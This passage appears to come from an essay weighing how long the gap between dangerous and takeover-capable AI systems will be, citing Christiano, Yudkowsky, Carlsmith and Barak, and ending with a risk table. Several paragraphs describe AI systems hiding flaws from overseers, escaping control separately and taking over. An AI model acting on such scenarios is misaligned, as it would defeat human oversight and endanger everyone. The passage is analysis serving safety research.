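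A falling failure rate can also be misleading. If each generation of models fails a tenth as often but does ten times as much work, the number of failures stays the same, and each failure is more serious because the models are stronger. One of Barak's critics therefore wants developers to bring failures in today's easier cases close to zero before they build anything more capable. Another commenter warns that researchers who aim at zero will mistake every drop in the rate for a solution.

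AI systems might do much of the repair work themselves. Christiano expects them to generate and critique ideas well before they can double the pace of AI research, and he thinks by then they could greatly speed up alignment research too. According to Barak, Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI will either be too weak to help much or too dangerous to trust. Carlsmith hopes for a stage in between, where systems that follow instructions about as reliably as today's could do a great deal of safety research.

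Redwood Research found a gap between AI performance on easily checked work and on work that needs judgement, so AI systems would probably do best on a known failure with a reliable test, such as the flaw that looks the same at every scale. They are not suited to finding a failure that nobody has imagined or proving that a model is not hiding something.

### Whether people would act on the lessons

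Christiano thinks companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, whereas engineers usually have to fix a problem before their product works. In that case, nothing would force companies to solve alignment until it was too late. He also thinks there may be no clear warning, and that even a consensus about the danger could lead to a useless response. In 2019 he gave humanity about an even chance of meeting such a challenge, and the response to COVID lowered his confidence.

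The 2026 pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic are more encouraging than he might have expected, but they lasted only weeks, and the companies mostly chose the terms themselves. One of Barak's readers asks for the least worrying event that would actually stop development, and notes that companies can change voluntary policies that become inconvenient.

### What a long interval costs

During the interval, people are exposed to systems that can already do serious harm and to what criminals, terrorists and hostile states can do with them. A longer interval prolongs that exposure.

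Dangerous capabilities also spread to open models. With the lag of six to ten months that AISI measured for open models' hacking, anyone with enough computers could use the first dangerous capability for the last three to seven months of a 13-month interval, or about the last 23 to 27 months of a 32.6-month interval. If the lag were only four months, the figures would be 9 and nearly 29 months. Defenders would have the same tools, and Barak expects a society equipped with AI to be better at defending itself. The balance depends on whether defenders adopt the tools as quickly as attackers do.

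Yudkowsky expects that within two years of the first developer becoming able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. If the leaders slow down while everyone else catches up, more organisations will be close to the full combination when it arrives, and the outcome may depend most on the least careful of them.

In Carlsmith's cases of uncoordinated takeover, a longer period can help or hurt. Many AIs might escape separately over several years, unaware of one another, until people had lost control. But if two escapes come six months apart, people have time to deal with the first before the second. The extra time helps as long as people contain escapes faster than new ones occur.

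Alarm may also fade as early problems are corrected. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) describes how alignment work can create a false sense of security that leads people to skip precautions. It also describes a "dangerous valley", in which work on a system makes it safe enough for its developer to want to use but not safe enough for everyone else. Both could easily happen during an interval with many modest failures and quick patches. Each successful patch also removes a warning that might have persuaded a government to act.

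### When a longer interval helps, does nothing or harms

A simple model shows how much depends on the kind of flaw. Suppose there is an even chance that the AI systems under development contain a flaw that would cause a catastrophe if it survived to the end of the interval. Each opportunity to correct a flaw that people can see has a one in three probability of removing it, which is roughly OpenAI's record if its September repair holds. The 112-day cycle gives three opportunities in 13 months and eight in 32.6 months. Some rows add a 2% risk each year that somebody uses the weaker systems to cause an equally bad disaster.

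| Assumption | Risk with 13 months | Risk with 32.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| The flaw shows at every scale | 15% | 2% |
| The same, plus the yearly risk | 17% | 7% |
| The flaw shows at every scale, but each repair is half as likely to hide it as to remove it | 21% | 17% |
| The flaw appears only when the AI can take over | 50% | 50% |
| The same, plus the yearly risk | 51% | 53% |

The extra months help a great deal when the flaw is visible and repairs fix it, but much less when some repairs only hide it. If the flaw cannot appear early, the extra months do not help, and they do slight harm once the yearly risk is counted.

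Real systems could have either kind of flaw. With the 2% yearly risk, the longer interval is better unless at least 86% of serious flaws stay hidden until the AI can take over. At a yearly risk of 5%, the break-even point falls to about 55%. Yudkowsky's rough guess that half of the problems arrive late is below both figures, so the longer interval is still slightly better. He would object to the rest of the calculation, because he does not expect a repair to a visible flaw to keep working once the AI can take over. If he is right, the visible flaws belong in the last two rows as well.
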